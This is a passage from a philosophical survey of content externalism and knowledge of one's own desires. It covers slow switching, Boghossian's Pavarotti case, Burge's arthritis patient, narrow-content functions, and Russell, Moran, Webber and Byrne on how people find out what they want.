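Burge rejects step 3 because he thinks Oscar still knows what he wanted. Burge says he always took the switched person to keep the old concept alongside the new one. Having a concept is an ability, and people do not usually lose an ability by moving, especially if they still have a use for it. According to Burge, memory normally keeps both the content of an earlier thought and the person's attitude to it, through a causal connection with that thought. So when Oscar remembers the evening in the garden, he remembers wanting water. He may be unable to say whether that is the liquid he drinks now, but he lacks only comparative knowledge.

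Memory of a want needs to keep the attitude as well as the content. If it kept only the content, Oscar would know that he had been thinking about water that evening, but not that he had wanted any.

Ludlow objected that Oscar's new surroundings determine the contents of all his present thoughts, so he could no longer think the content of a preserved memory. As Kraay says, this begs the question, since Burge does not believe that present surroundings determine every content. But Kraay also observes that Burge's view of memory is an empirical claim and that he gives no scientific evidence for it. Ludlow also gives none for his claim that the old contents fade.

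Jay Richardson, a philosopher at Université Grenoble Alpes, argues that Boghossian and his critics have all overlooked the science of memory, and that a treatment based on it could replace the purely a priori ones. *Slow switching and the psychology of memory*, published in *Mind & Language*, sets out parts of a theory of what episodic memories represent (memories of events a person has lived through, as opposed to facts they have learned), and uses it to defend externalism against the memory argument.

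The psychologist Susan Engel, whom Bernecker quotes, describes recall as mostly construction. People assemble a memory when they need it, from pieces they may have stored separately, and they commonly change, add and leave out details. If she is right, asking whether Oscar's memory has kept its content or exchanged it is too simple. He may have kept an image of the tap in his old kitchen and today put together the sentence "I wanted water" to go with it. Which liquid the memory is about would then depend on how much the image and the sentence each contribute. Bernecker accepts that memory processes what it stores, but he thinks Engel goes too far, because a memory has to be true to what happened.

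Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, raises another problem, which arises for people who have never been switched. He argues that no feature of a memory, such as a feeling of familiarity, lets a person tell it from an imagining by reflection alone. A woman who seems to remember wanting to be a doctor when she was six may only be imagining it, because her mother has told the story so often. She is unsure whether she ever had the want, whereas Oscar's difficulty is about what his want was for.

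### Peter and the two Pavarottis

Ludlow also objected that preserved memories can lead to faulty reasoning. Suppose Oscar falls into a lake on Twin Earth and thinks that water is wet. He remembers having had the same thought on Earth, and concludes that he has now thought it at least twice. If his memory has kept its old content, he has had two different thoughts once each, so his reasoning is bad, although nothing seems wrong with it.

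Boghossian had already used a case of this kind against externalism. Peter loves opera, and once saw Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo. Someone then moves Peter to Twin Earth without his noticing, and he spends years there buying the records of Twin Pavarotti and reading interviews with him. One day he reasons as follows:

1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. The man I heard singing yesterday was Pavarotti.
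3. So the man I heard singing yesterday has swum in Lake Taupo.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*, if externalism is true, line 1 expresses Peter's memory of the man on Earth, while line 2 expresses a belief he got from hearing the man on Twin Earth. The argument is invalid because the two lines are about different men, but Peter could think about it all day without finding the flaw. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) counts a similar argument about water as equivocation, even though the reasoner's logical skills seem fine.

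In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: a rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone, Peter cannot, and Peter is fully rational. The reason to accept the first claim is that we want to distinguish lacking information from mishandling it. If a scientist secretly put someone's brain in a vat last night, that person has many false beliefs this morning, but he is not being irrational. If a person needs information about the outside world to avoid simple fallacies, it is hard to say what would count as mishandling information.

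Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria give up the claim that Peter is rational. They hold that being rational, like being moral, can depend on luck, and that Peter has been unlucky. De Sa Pereira (2024) agrees that whether someone's reasoning is sound depends partly on luck with their surroundings, but denies that this threatens rationality.

Mark Sainsbury and Tye accept that a rational person can commit a simple fallacy. They compare Peter with someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and who agrees that Rudolph has four legs. The listener doesn't know that the speaker used "Rudolph" first for a reindeer and then for a human being. The conclusion was reasonable because the listener had reasonably assumed that there was only one Rudolph.

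Boghossian replies that not everyone who misses a contradiction is reasonable. He mentions a television pundit who boasted that nobody had helped him when he was on welfare. We could answer that the pundit would have found his mistake if he had thought for a moment, whereas thinking would not help Peter. Boghossian objects that this answer assumes the disputed claim that reflection can fail to reveal a difference between two of a person's concepts. But the Twin Earth examples gave externalists a reason to believe this apart from Peter's case. The answer does at least explain why we would criticise the pundit and not Peter.

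Internalists may face the problem too. Manuel Pérez Otero argues in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed* (2014) that it challenges every theory of content, and that externalists have the more promising replies.

### One man throughout

Stephen Schiffer, Burge and Sanford Goldberg deny that Peter commits a fallacy. They hold that he uses "Pavarotti" to refer to one man throughout a single piece of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this man is Twin Pavarotti. The argument is then valid, but line 1 expresses a false memory, because Peter never saw Twin Pavarotti swim. It is also odd for the memory to be about Twin Pavarotti when the sight of Pavarotti produced it.

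The man could instead be the Pavarotti of Earth. This fits better with Burge's view that memory keeps its old content, and Boghossian reports that Burge relied on preserved memory to keep Peter's reasoning free of hidden equivocation. Line 1 is then true, and line 2 is false because the singer Peter heard yesterday was somebody else. On either version, Peter is wrong about his own past or about who was singing, but he has reasoned correctly from a false premise, as rational people often do.

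T. Parent reaches a similar result while allowing that "Pavarotti" changes its reference. He suggests that Peter tacitly assumes the two men are the same, so his mistake is a false assumption, not a fallacy. Boghossian considers the parallel suggestion that a switched person tacitly assumes that twin water is water. He replies that such a person could not think this on purpose. Someone with the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask himself whether coriander is diamond. But someone who does not know that he has two concepts of "water" cannot set out to compare them, and if he happened to think that twin water is water, he would take himself to have thought that water is water. Boghossian also insists that the problem affects general terms like "water" just as much as names, although some critics have thought it special to names.

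### Acting on an old want

Boghossian's cases all end in a belief, but the same thing can go wrong when someone is deciding what to do. Suppose that after the swim at Lake Taupo, Pavarotti saw Peter shivering on the shore and lent him a towel. Peter left without thanking him, and has wanted to thank him ever since. After some years on Twin Earth, he reasons as follows:

1. I want to thank Pavarotti for the towel.
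2. Pavarotti will be signing records in town on Saturday.
3. So I'll go into town on Saturday and thank him.

If Peter's want has kept its content, he wants to thank Pavarotti, who lent him the towel, but his belief about Saturday is about Twin Pavarotti. A want gives someone a reason to do something only if doing it would help them get what they want, and queuing to meet Twin Pavarotti does not help Peter thank Pavarotti. It doesn't serve a newer want either, because Peter has never formed a want to thank Twin Pavarotti, who did nothing for him. So although his want is sincere and his belief is true, together they give him no reason to make the trip.

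The mistake also makes Peter stop wanting to thank the man, even though he has not got what he wanted. He goes home satisfied that he has thanked him at last, so he will not try again.

We can apply the one-man reply to this case too. If "Pavarotti" refers to the man on Earth throughout, Peter is wrong about who will be signing records, like someone who thanks the wrong brother. If it refers to Twin Pavarotti throughout, then Peter wants to thank Twin Pavarotti, and on Saturday he does. But the false memory matters more here than in the argument about the swim. Peter wants to thank this man only because he mistakenly believes that this man lent him a towel. If someone told Peter the whole story, he would surely say that he had thanked the wrong person. That favours the man on Earth as the referent, by the test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Goldberg.

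People often do one thing for several reasons, which is a problem for either version. Suppose Peter also wants the singer to sign a record he bought last week. This want is about Twin Pavarotti. Peter decides to go into town because he can thank the singer and get the signature on the same trip. If his belief about Saturday is about Pavarotti, it is false and irrelevant to the signature, and if it is about Twin Pavarotti, it is true but irrelevant to the towel. A defender of the one-man reply can still insist that one of the two wants changes its content when Peter considers them together, but the only reason to say so is to save his reasoning from a fallacy.

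Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, raises a related objection to Burge. On Burge's view, as Sorgiovanni reads it, a person's reasons for a belief are rational relations between their mental states, and a slow switch can prevent someone from knowing what those relations are. The same seems to be true of reasons for acting. Peter may know that he wants to thank Pavarotti and that he believes Pavarotti will be in town, and still be unable to tell by reflection whether the belief is relevant to the want. Compatibilists gave up comparative knowledge because someone can know each of their thoughts without it. But deciding what to do also requires seeing which of one's beliefs are about the things one wants.

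None of this makes Peter foolish. Sainsbury and Tye compare someone who reasons as he does with an agent who thinks carefully about what to do, reaches the conclusion that the available information supports, and still does the wrong thing, all of which Peter did on Saturday.

### Plans, promises and written instructions

According to Boghossian, if Burge is right that people have the concepts of the experts in their community, they must acquire pairs of easily confused concepts all the time, as they drift between groups that use words differently. Biff, with his two kinds of "chicory", is a more ordinary example than Peter. Suppose that as a young man in America he planned to grow chicory when he retired, and that he has now retired to London.

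If the plan has kept its old content, it is a plan to grow the American leaf. When Biff buys seed marked "chicory" in London and sows it, he wrongly thinks he is carrying out that plan. This need not be a great loss, since he can change the plan when he likes. If he learned that there were two leaves, he could ask himself which one he would rather have in the garden now, and it might well be the British one.

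Biff would not have that freedom if, before leaving America, he had promised his mother that he would plant chicory in her memory. They both meant the American leaf, and what he owes her depends on what they understood at the time, so later changes in his vocabulary do not alter it. If he plants the British leaf, he breaks his promise, though in good faith, and his relatives in America can tell this more easily than he can. On Burge's view of memory, Biff could at least remember correctly what he promised. On Ludlow's view, once the new concept had replaced the old one, Biff would falsely remember having promised to plant the British leaf, and this false memory would not even be useful.

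Whether a written note is a better guide than memory to what someone used to want depends on whether memory keeps its old content. Suppose Biff wrote himself a note in America, "Plant chicory by the south wall", and finds it again in London. In the note, "chicory" refers to the American leaf, because that is how he and everyone around him used the word when he wrote it. But Biff reads the note as he would read anything else in London, and takes it to be about the British leaf. If Burge is right, Biff would have done better to rely on his memory, which might have kept the old content, than to interpret the note afresh. If Ludlow is right, the note is the better guide, because Biff's memory has changed and the note still shows where and when he wrote it. Someone who knew how Americans use the word could work out from this what he had wanted.

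Such details matter most when other people have to follow the instructions and can no longer consult the writer. Suppose Biff has had a stroke and can say only a few words, and a gardener in London finds the note. If she asks Biff what he wants planted, he will say "chicory", which won't help her choose between the leaves. She would learn more from the American address at the top of the page, and a seed packet pinned to it would show her for certain which leaf he meant.

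## Wanting something one only partly understands

Biff lets greengrocers correct him about chicory, so his idea of the plant does not determine which leaf he wants. Most people are in the same position with many words. They ask a mechanic for a new gasket, or a doctor for something for their arthritis, without being able to say exactly what a gasket or arthritis is. Burge's first argument for externalism concerned people like this, and it does not involve a second planet or someone being moved without noticing.

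### The arthritis in Bert's thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient who knows a fair amount about his arthritis. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he would rather have it than liver cancer. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. He is Bert, whose correction posed a problem for internalists earlier in this report.

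Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, pains and history, in a community where "arthritis", as doctors use it and dictionaries define it, also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including ones in the thigh. Nobody has taught this man a word for arthritis alone, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the idea. So his thoughts are about this wider class of ailments, which we can call tharthritis, and not about arthritis. The difference does not depend on the doctor's correction. Burge remarks that the contents of the patient's thoughts would still have differed if he had dropped dead when he first voiced his fear.

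Suppose Bert tells the doctor, "I want treatment for the arthritis in my thigh." If Burge is right, no treatment could satisfy this want, because there is no such thing as arthritis in the thigh. If Bert had the same ache and said the same words in the other community, he would be expressing a want for treatment for tharthritis in his thigh, and the doctor there may be able to treat it.

The case depends on deference. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, says that a speaker uses an expression deferentially when what it refers to depends on how others in the community use it. Putnam had already described a division of labour in which most people can talk about elms because a few people can recognise them. Burge went further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains, and held that experts help to fix what other people think as well as what their words mean.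 He made the same argument about sofas and contracts, so it applies beyond diseases and other natural kinds.

Burge has two main reasons for holding that Bert has the community's concept of arthritis. One is that we would ordinarily use the word to report all his other attitudes, such as his correct belief that he has arthritis in his wrists. It would be strange to withdraw these reports because of one mistake about his thigh. The other is that Bert, when corrected, accepts that he was wrong about arthritis rather than protesting that he meant something else by the word. Both reasons reflect a more general thought, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* finds in several of Burge's arguments. People can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature; otherwise they could think about very little.

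### What the doctor knows better

The doctor knows better than Bert what counts as arthritis, and probably what would relieve him, but she doesn't know better than he does which content his want has. She learns that he wants treatment for arthritis by hearing him say so, and on Burge's view his report is correct. Oscar's want, by contrast, had one of two contents that the operative could tell apart and Oscar could not. To know something comparable about Bert, the doctor would have to know how another community used the word "arthritis", which is not medical knowledge.

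Still, the doctor knows that what Bert wants does not exist, and he doesn't. So in one ordinary sense of "knowing what he wants", she knows more than he does. But she should not send him home for that reason. Bert wants treatment for arthritis only because he wants his thigh to stop hurting and thinks arthritis is the cause. Once she corrects him, he no longer wants arthritis treatment but still wants relief, which is why Burge's patient then asks what else might be wrong.

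Deference to experts can do more harm when the person is not there to ask. Suppose Bert's father suffered for years from an ailment of the thigh that the family called arthritis. Bert leaves money in his will for "arthritis research", and his executor gives it to a laboratory that studies joints. If experts settle what Bert's word applies to, the executor has done what Bert wanted. Yet Bert wanted to help people who suffer as his father did, and he would surely have said so if he had learned in time that arthritis affects only joints. He deferred to doctors about the word, but it doesn't follow that he let them decide what he cared about. By contrast, a bride who wants a gold ring wants whatever the jeweller would certify as gold, and she would rely on the jeweller to tell her whether she had got it.

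The doctor can also be corrected. *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (Sawyer 2003) discusses an objection from Åsa Wikforss, who points out that the experts' definition might be wrong. Researchers might discover that arthritis can affect the ligaments as well as the joints. The community that uses the word more widely could be our own in the future, with a better theory of the same disease. In that case Bert's mistake may be an ordinary factual one, and an internalist can say that Bert has the same concept in both communities.

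Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates, and is entitled to stipulate, that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. Bert and his doctor may be unable to tell whether he has misunderstood the word or she has a false theory, but Burge can, because he made up the story. This answers Wikforss, but her point still matters for wants. If the doctors turned out to be wrong about arthritis, Bert's want might have been satisfiable all along. In deferring to them, he relies on them to be right about the disease, without letting their opinion determine what the disease is.

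### Whether Bert knows what he wants

In Burge's example, Bert thinks he can have arthritis in his thigh. Burge holds that Bert still has thoughts about arthritis. A natural objection is that Bert then has a concept he does not understand, so he does not really know what he is thinking or asking for.

Externalists reply that a person can have a thought without being able to explain it. Sawyer distinguishes a concept from its explication, meaning a correct general account of what the concept applies to. She illustrates this with another of Burge's examples. A man who can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, not meant for sitting on, and he proposes sensible tests of this theory. He fully grasps the concept of a sofa, though his theory of sofas is false. If he says that he wants a sofa for his chapel, we know what he wants, and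 he seems to know it too.

Bert's case is less favourable, because he misapplies the word as well as misdescribing the disease. Sawyer compares this sort of mistake to calling overstuffed armchairs sofas, and counts it as a partial grasp of the concept. We would still say that a shopper who makes this mistake wants a sofa. But if the shop delivers such an armchair, she will be content without realising that she hasn't got what she wanted. So the reply establishes that she can want a sofa and correctly say that she does, but not that she could recognise what would satisfy that want, which is often what people mean when they ask whether someone knows what she wants.

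Henry Jackman argues in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that self-knowledge gives no reason to prefer internalism to externalism, since internalists have to say that Bert's concept changed without his noticing when the doctor corrected him. If a switched traveller's failure to notice a change in content shows that he never knew his thoughts, Bert's failure to notice should show that he never knew his either.

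Jackman adds that internalists face this problem more often, because few people move unknowingly between communities, but nearly everyone is ready to accept correction about nearly all their words. If frequent switches would make twin contents relevant even for people who have never moved, frequent corrections should make alternative concepts relevant even for people who have never been corrected. Externalists can also explain the traveller's mistake by saying that he did not know his surroundings had changed. Bert is not mistaken about anything around him when he says afterwards that he had been thinking about arthritis, so internalists must say that he is wrong about his own thoughts.

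Internalists can reply, with Akeel Bilgrami, that people who accept a correction are deciding to speak in a way that others will understand better, rather than concluding that their earlier belief was false. Jackman finds this implausible as a general account of why people defer, and for beliefs he seems right, since Bert says that he was wrong. But a want is neither true nor false, so Bert has nothing to take back. He is likely to say, "Well, I want something for whatever it is", which sounds like the same want in better words. Jackman's argument is therefore weaker for wants, though it is still an objection to an internalist who claims that people can always compare their past wants with their present ones.

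### A concept of Bert's own

Gabriel Segal holds, contrary to Burge's argument, that Bert has a concept of his own, which he wrongly associates with the English word "arthritis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segal finds it odd to credit someone with the concept of arthritis who does not realise that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Bert's belief is hard to state in English because no English word covers just the cases he would count as arthritis.

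Segal also argues from the definition of "arthritis". For an expert, "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" express one concept. Bert would defer to experts about both expressions, so if deference gave him the experts' concepts, he too would have only one concept. But he wants treatment for arthritis in his thigh, and not for an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which he would see at once was nonsense. Burge would deny that sameness of meaning makes the two thoughts the same. As Sawyer notes, Burge holds that a competent speaker can coherently doubt whether two synonyms apply to the same things. This reply answers the argument, but it implies that what experts say about Bert's words does not settle everything about how he thinks.

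Segal's view makes better sense of what Bert does next. If he wants treatment for tharthritis, a doctor who treats the rheumatism in his thigh has given him what he wanted, whereas on Burge's view she has given him something else that he is glad to have. Segal's view fits less well when Bert asks a pharmacist for the best arthritis tablets, because he wants her to go by her own understanding of the word and would be alarmed to learn that she had tried to go by his. Sawyer also reports Burge's more general complaint that internalists must reinterpret what people say on a very large scale. Since most people are a little wrong about most things, internalism would imply that hardly any two people ever want the same thing.

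In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey argues that the case does not come close to showing what both internalists and externalists have taken it to show. Many philosophers prefer a compromise on which Burge is right about the contents we ordinarily report, but Bert also has narrow contents.

### A rule from surroundings to satisfiers

One way to understand narrow content is as a rule. Stephen White and Jerry Fodor proposed that what the twins share is a function, which takes a person's surroundings as its input and gives a wide content as its output. For the want that Oscar expresses with "I want water", we can take the output to be the stuff that would satisfy it:

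*f*(Earth) = H2O

*f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Oscar and his duplicate have the same function *f* but different surroundings, so they want different liquids. The input to *f* has to include where the person acquired the concept as well as where he is now, which is why Oscar still wants H2O on his first morning on Twin Earth. If a slow switch later makes him want XYZ, the output changes while *f* stays the same, which leaves him something constant to know.

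Oscar can know *f* without knowing its output, just as a child can know how to double a number without knowing which number is in a sealed envelope. He can ask himself what he wants under different suppositions about his environment. A glass of XYZ is what he wants if the liquid in his taps and lakes has always been XYZ, but not if it has always been H2O. He can work this out by reflection alone, without knowing which supposition is true.

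The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the wording of these questions matters on Chalmers's version of the view. Oscar must suppose that the lakes *do* contain XYZ, not ask what would have been true if they *had*. On Earth, the answer to that question is that the lakes would not have contained water. Chalmers identifies the narrow content of a thought with the complete possibilities in which the thought counts as true when the thinker supposes them to be actual. Each possibility specifies who the thinker is and what time it is for them, and philosophers call such a possibility a centred world.

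This also gives the want a satisfaction condition, which a function alone lacks. Oscar's want is satisfied in any centred world *w* if he drinks *f*(*w*) there. The table compares this condition with the two wide contents.

| How things might be | A want for H2O | A want for XYZ | A want for *f*(*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar's taps have always run with H2O, and he drinks H2O | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
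| His taps have always run with XYZ, and he drinks XYZ | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| His taps have always run with H2O, and he drinks XYZ | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

The last column describes Oscar's point of view better than the other two because it doesn't depend on anything he would have to learn from a chemist.

Jackson defends a similar view without starting from wide content. He and a duplicate may each believe that there is an apple above his own head. Even if only one of them is right, both take things to be the same way from their own positions. Jackson thinks that the twins' thoughts about water are similarly alike, in that each thinks of the watery stuff that he himself has dealings with.

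Jackson also describes hearing a man on the phone through a partition without knowing who he is. The man is Fred. Suppose Jackson wants him to lower his voice. Only Fred can satisfy this want, but Jackson does not want anything of Fred in particular, and he can know his own mind without knowing the man's name. Jackson thinks people before modern chemistry stood in the same relation to H2O. It would be very odd to tell an Englishman of 1750 that he had wanted H2O all his life, and that chemists would one day discover this about him.

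### Objections to the rule

In *Other Bodies*, Burge rejects the comparison with positions. A word like "here" refers to different places on different occasions while its meaning in English stays the same. But "water" in English always refers to water, so an English speaker who called XYZ "water" would be wrong wherever he stood. This is one of Burge's reasons for denying that the twins share a thought, as they might if they both said "this".

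Jackson replies that the twins' words differ in reference only if they involve some relation to the speaker. If "water" meant any watery liquid, both men's words would cover both liquids. He adds a case in which contact with the stuff cannot explain the difference. Scientists on Earth infer from a gap in the periodic table that there is an element, which they call "elusium", that never interacts with anything they can detect. Their twins do the same, but a different element fills their gap. If both teams want to isolate "elusium", they want different elements, although neither has ever come across either. It seems each team must be thinking of the element missing from its own table. Jackson grants that the reference of many words depends on the speaker's surroundings. He denies only that this shows how speakers take things to be, so Burge's point about the English word does not refute him.

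It is harder to say what *f* is. Two of its outputs do not give us the rule, and as Fodor admitted, we cannot state it in English if English words have wide contents. We might try "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", but "liquid" and "lake" may have twins too. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker ask what has to stay the same as we vary the surroundings. If it is only the sound of the word, *f* must also give an output for a place where "water" means fur. If it is the wide content, *f* always gives H2O. If it is the narrow content, we must already know *f* to work it out. Chalmers avoids this circle by starting from what Oscar would conclude about each possibility, but Oscar needs those possibilities described in words that have no twins, and critics doubt that there are enough such words.

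Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made the most sustained attack on internalism in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarise its thesis as the claim that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless". Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that we can assign the same contents to duplicates, but argue that such contents serve no useful purpose. Contents should at least determine, given the circumstances, whether a thought is true.

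Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's best-known example is Mirror Man, the left half of whose brain is an exact mirror image of the right. He has two simultaneous thoughts, one in each half, and would express both as "Kit is human". In one thought, which is true, "Kit" refers to a person on his left. In the other, which is false, it refers to a wax replica on his right. He could instead have two wants that he would express as "I want Kit to wave", when only the person waves. The wants are exactly alike from the inside, so they must share a rule. They also belong to the same man at the same time in the same world, so the rule has only one input and can give only one output. Yet one want is satisfied and the other is not. The rule could take the particular thought as a further input, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that this leads to an extreme form of relativism about content.

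Anandi Hattiangadi answers that the two halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers, but the book has other examples to which this does not apply. Chalmers suggests that a thought's content could depend on which particular thought it is, as well as on what it is like. Duplicates' thoughts might then differ in content, but the view would still be, in his words, "internalist enough to be interesting". This concession matters little to the question of authority, because someone can know her own wants whether or not a duplicate would share them. Mirror Man is no better off than the woman with two cousins called Vinnie, since neither can tell by reflection that they have two wants.

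Deference makes a more ordinary difficulty. Chalmers observes that almost any expression, arguably even "zero", can refer to different things in the mouths of twins who use it deferentially. He therefore sets deferential uses aside when he asks which expressions have their reference fixed from within. He denies that every use is deferential, and says that arguments like Putnam's do not, on the face of it, extend to the central uses of "friend" and "bachelor". But Bert does defer about "arthritis", and we can write a rule *g* for him too:

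*g*(our community) = arthritis

*g*(the other community) = tharthritis

The rule is roughly "whatever ailment people around me call 'arthritis'". Bert has other beliefs about the ailment, but he defers to the experts where they disagree with him. His doctor does not defer, so her rule picks out arthritis in both communities. If both of them want a cure for arthritis, their desires have the same wide content but different narrow contents. Bert's rule also contains very little information about the ailment. He can know the rule by reflection and still have to ask someone what he has asked for. A man who asks a pharmacist for a tablet whose name he copied from a friend's prescription would be in much the same position.

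## How people find out what they want

The man at the pharmacy is sure he wants his tablet, though he cannot say what it is. Many people have the opposite problem. They understand well enough what it would mean to move to the city, or to have a mother-in-law come to live with them, but cannot tell whether they want it. They would have these doubts even if externalism were false. Any account of how people know their desires should therefore explain how its method can fail someone who has always lived in the same environment, as well as whether a slow switch makes the method less reliable.

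### Whatever ends the restlessness

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), argued that the natural view of desire is almost completely backwards. On that view, a person imagines something and desires it, and the desire makes them restless and leads them to act. Russell thought the restlessness comes first. A hungry animal cannot keep still, goes to places where it has often found food, eats, and lies down. He called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle, and defined its purpose as the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts, but it need not have any idea of it, just as a bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks.

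Russell thought that human desire works in the same way, with a belief added. Some discomfort pushes a person to act, and the person forms an opinion about what would end the discomfort. The opinion may well be wrong, because only experience can show what ends it. Few people misjudge hunger, but he expected mistakes about sexual desire in people who had little experience of satisfying it. Civilised life makes mistakes easier, since people who suppress an impulse do not learn where it would have led.

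His example is a man whose lover has jilted him and wounded his vanity. The man naturally wants revenge, but he is too proud to admit how badly he is hurt, and too sure of his own humanity to suspect himself of anything so crude. He feels restless without knowing why, and eventually decides that he wants to travel round the world. Believing this makes it partly true, because the thought that he lacks something he wants makes him uncomfortable enough to go. But he finds the East disappointing until he hears that the woman has been jilted too. He believes that he feels sorry for her, but he suddenly enjoys the tropical islands much more.

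The man is right that he wants something but wrong about what would satisfy him. His original mistake therefore concerns content, even though nobody has moved him to another planet. In Russell's view, people discover their own motives as they discover other people's, by observing actions and inferring the desires behind them. On this view, people have no peculiar access to their own desires, and they have privileged access only to the extent that they see more of their own behaviour than others do. Russell thought psychoanalysts were right to trust the outside observer over the patient.

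A slow switch makes no difference on this theory. If the object of Oscar's desire is anything that would end his thirst, he wants H2O and XYZ equally on both planets. If it is whatever actually ends his thirst, the object changes as soon as he drinks from a different tap. Either way, he never drinks contentedly without getting what he wanted. The theory is less believable in the case of the bride with the fake gold ring, because it implies that she has what she wanted once the ring has ended her restlessness.

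### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple, and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's theory of desire would imply that he had wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had already used a similar argument against William James's theory of knowledge. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar, into which the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog, but nobody could say that he had known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's theory of desire seems to imply that he wanted to fall into the cellar.

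One could reply that the purpose of a behaviour-cycle is the result that *tends* to end cycles of that kind, and searches for apples do not tend to end in punches. Griffin answers that we can't count how searches for apples usually end until we know which behaviour is a search for apples. A man walking towards the kitchen might be looking for an apple, for any sort of food, or for company, and these searches tend to end differently. We would therefore have to know what he wants before we could use the theory to find out.

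Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, thinks that Russell's theory can be partly repaired. We can require that the discomfort end pleasantly and as a result of behaviour it set off. This rules out Wittgenstein's punch, and a drug slipped into a man's coffee to cheer him up. But Wittgenstein also noticed that we can say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", which makes no sense if the wish was for whatever would satisfy it.

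Baumann concludes that getting what one wants and being contented are different things. Annie may get the ham sandwich she wanted, and afterwards be as hungry as before and sorry she ate it. Or she may have to take a cheese sandwich and enjoy it more than she would have enjoyed the ham. In both cases she wanted a ham sandwich, because that is what her desire specified. (He calls the first thing fulfilment and the second satisfaction, though a desire's "satisfaction condition", as most philosophers use the phrase, is what would fulfil it.)

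Baumann still thinks Russell was partly right. It would be very odd for Annie to say, "I want an apple, but eating one won't satisfy me in any way". Baumann compares this to the paradox G. E. Moore found in sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it". He infers that if a rational person believes she wants something, she also believes that getting it would satisfy her to some degree. A reluctant drug addict is an exception, because he believes he wants a drug that he expects to leave him more dissatisfied than satisfied.

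So contentment is evidence of what people want, but does not determine it. If ham sandwiches always disappoint Annie, she has a reason to stop wanting them or to reconsider whether she does want them. The rule is less useful for wants that people will not live to see fulfilled, such as Bert's wish to leave money for research, unless "satisfying" just means worthwhile. Oscar also cannot use the rule to find out which liquid he wants, since he would rightly expect either one to satisfy him.

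### Deciding what is worth wanting

Richard Moran thinks that people normally find out what they want by considering what is worth wanting, rather than by looking for evidence of their desires. A woman who is asked whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not into her mind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran extends this to other attitudes. If she wonders whether she is afraid of unemployment, she considers whether unemployment is something to fear, and if she wonders whether she wants to change jobs, she considers whether changing jobs is worth wanting. On Moran's view, she makes up her mind by answering the question, and in doing so she knows what she fears or wants.

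Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, explains that Moran thinks a person must see reasons for a desire in order to know it in the ordinary first-personal way. Moran does not claim that all desires begin in deliberation. A woman might correctly believe her therapist that she wants revenge, but if she sees no reason for revenge, she knows about her desire as she might know about somebody else's. Moran's kind of authority is therefore a form of peculiar access, though it comes from her power to make up her own mind and not from observing it better than others can. It concerns the attitude, since her deliberation settles whether she wants the thing she is considering.

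Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, asks what "worth wanting" means here. If it means "good", people's desires often don't match their judgments about what is worth wanting. Someone may decide it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself allowed that a person can want to do something precisely because it is disgusting, and still acknowledge the desire as their own.

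If "worth wanting" means attractive to the person, the woman must already know some of her desires before she can decide whether a new job is attractive, because she has to ask how much she wants a shorter commute or livelier colleagues. The only other source of knowledge that Moran provides is observation of her own behaviour, which other people can observe too and which is easy to misread. Webber cites Daniel, a character in Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, who decides to drown his cats to prove that he is not sentimental. Daniel has plenty of evidence about how he treats them, but he discovers that he cannot do it only when he reaches the edge of the Seine.

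The objection is convincing against Moran's view as a general account of how people know their desires. But the view could still be right about cases like that of the diner who had no settled preference until she chose the soup.

Webber takes his own account from Sartre, who thought that people mostly experience their desires in the way things look to them. A thirsty man sees a glass of water as inviting, and someone who wants to get to work on time hears the alarm clock as a demand to get up. The woman can find out whether she wants to change jobs by thinking about her commute and her colleagues and noticing how they strike her. Only she can be directly aware of how they strike her, so she has peculiar access to her desires. *Projection desire and transparency* also proposes that people's desires show in how they experience the world. But how things strike people can mislead them about particular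 desires. If the woman is exhausted, every prospect may look dreary, including the job she will want again after a night's sleep.

### Reading desires off the options

Byrne's account is closer to the example of looking at the sky. He proposes that people know their beliefs by following a simple rule, "if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*". Jim cannot go wrong by applying this rule to himself, because he can only reason from *p* if he already believes it. It would be a bad rule for finding out what Pam believes, since many things are true that she has never heard of.

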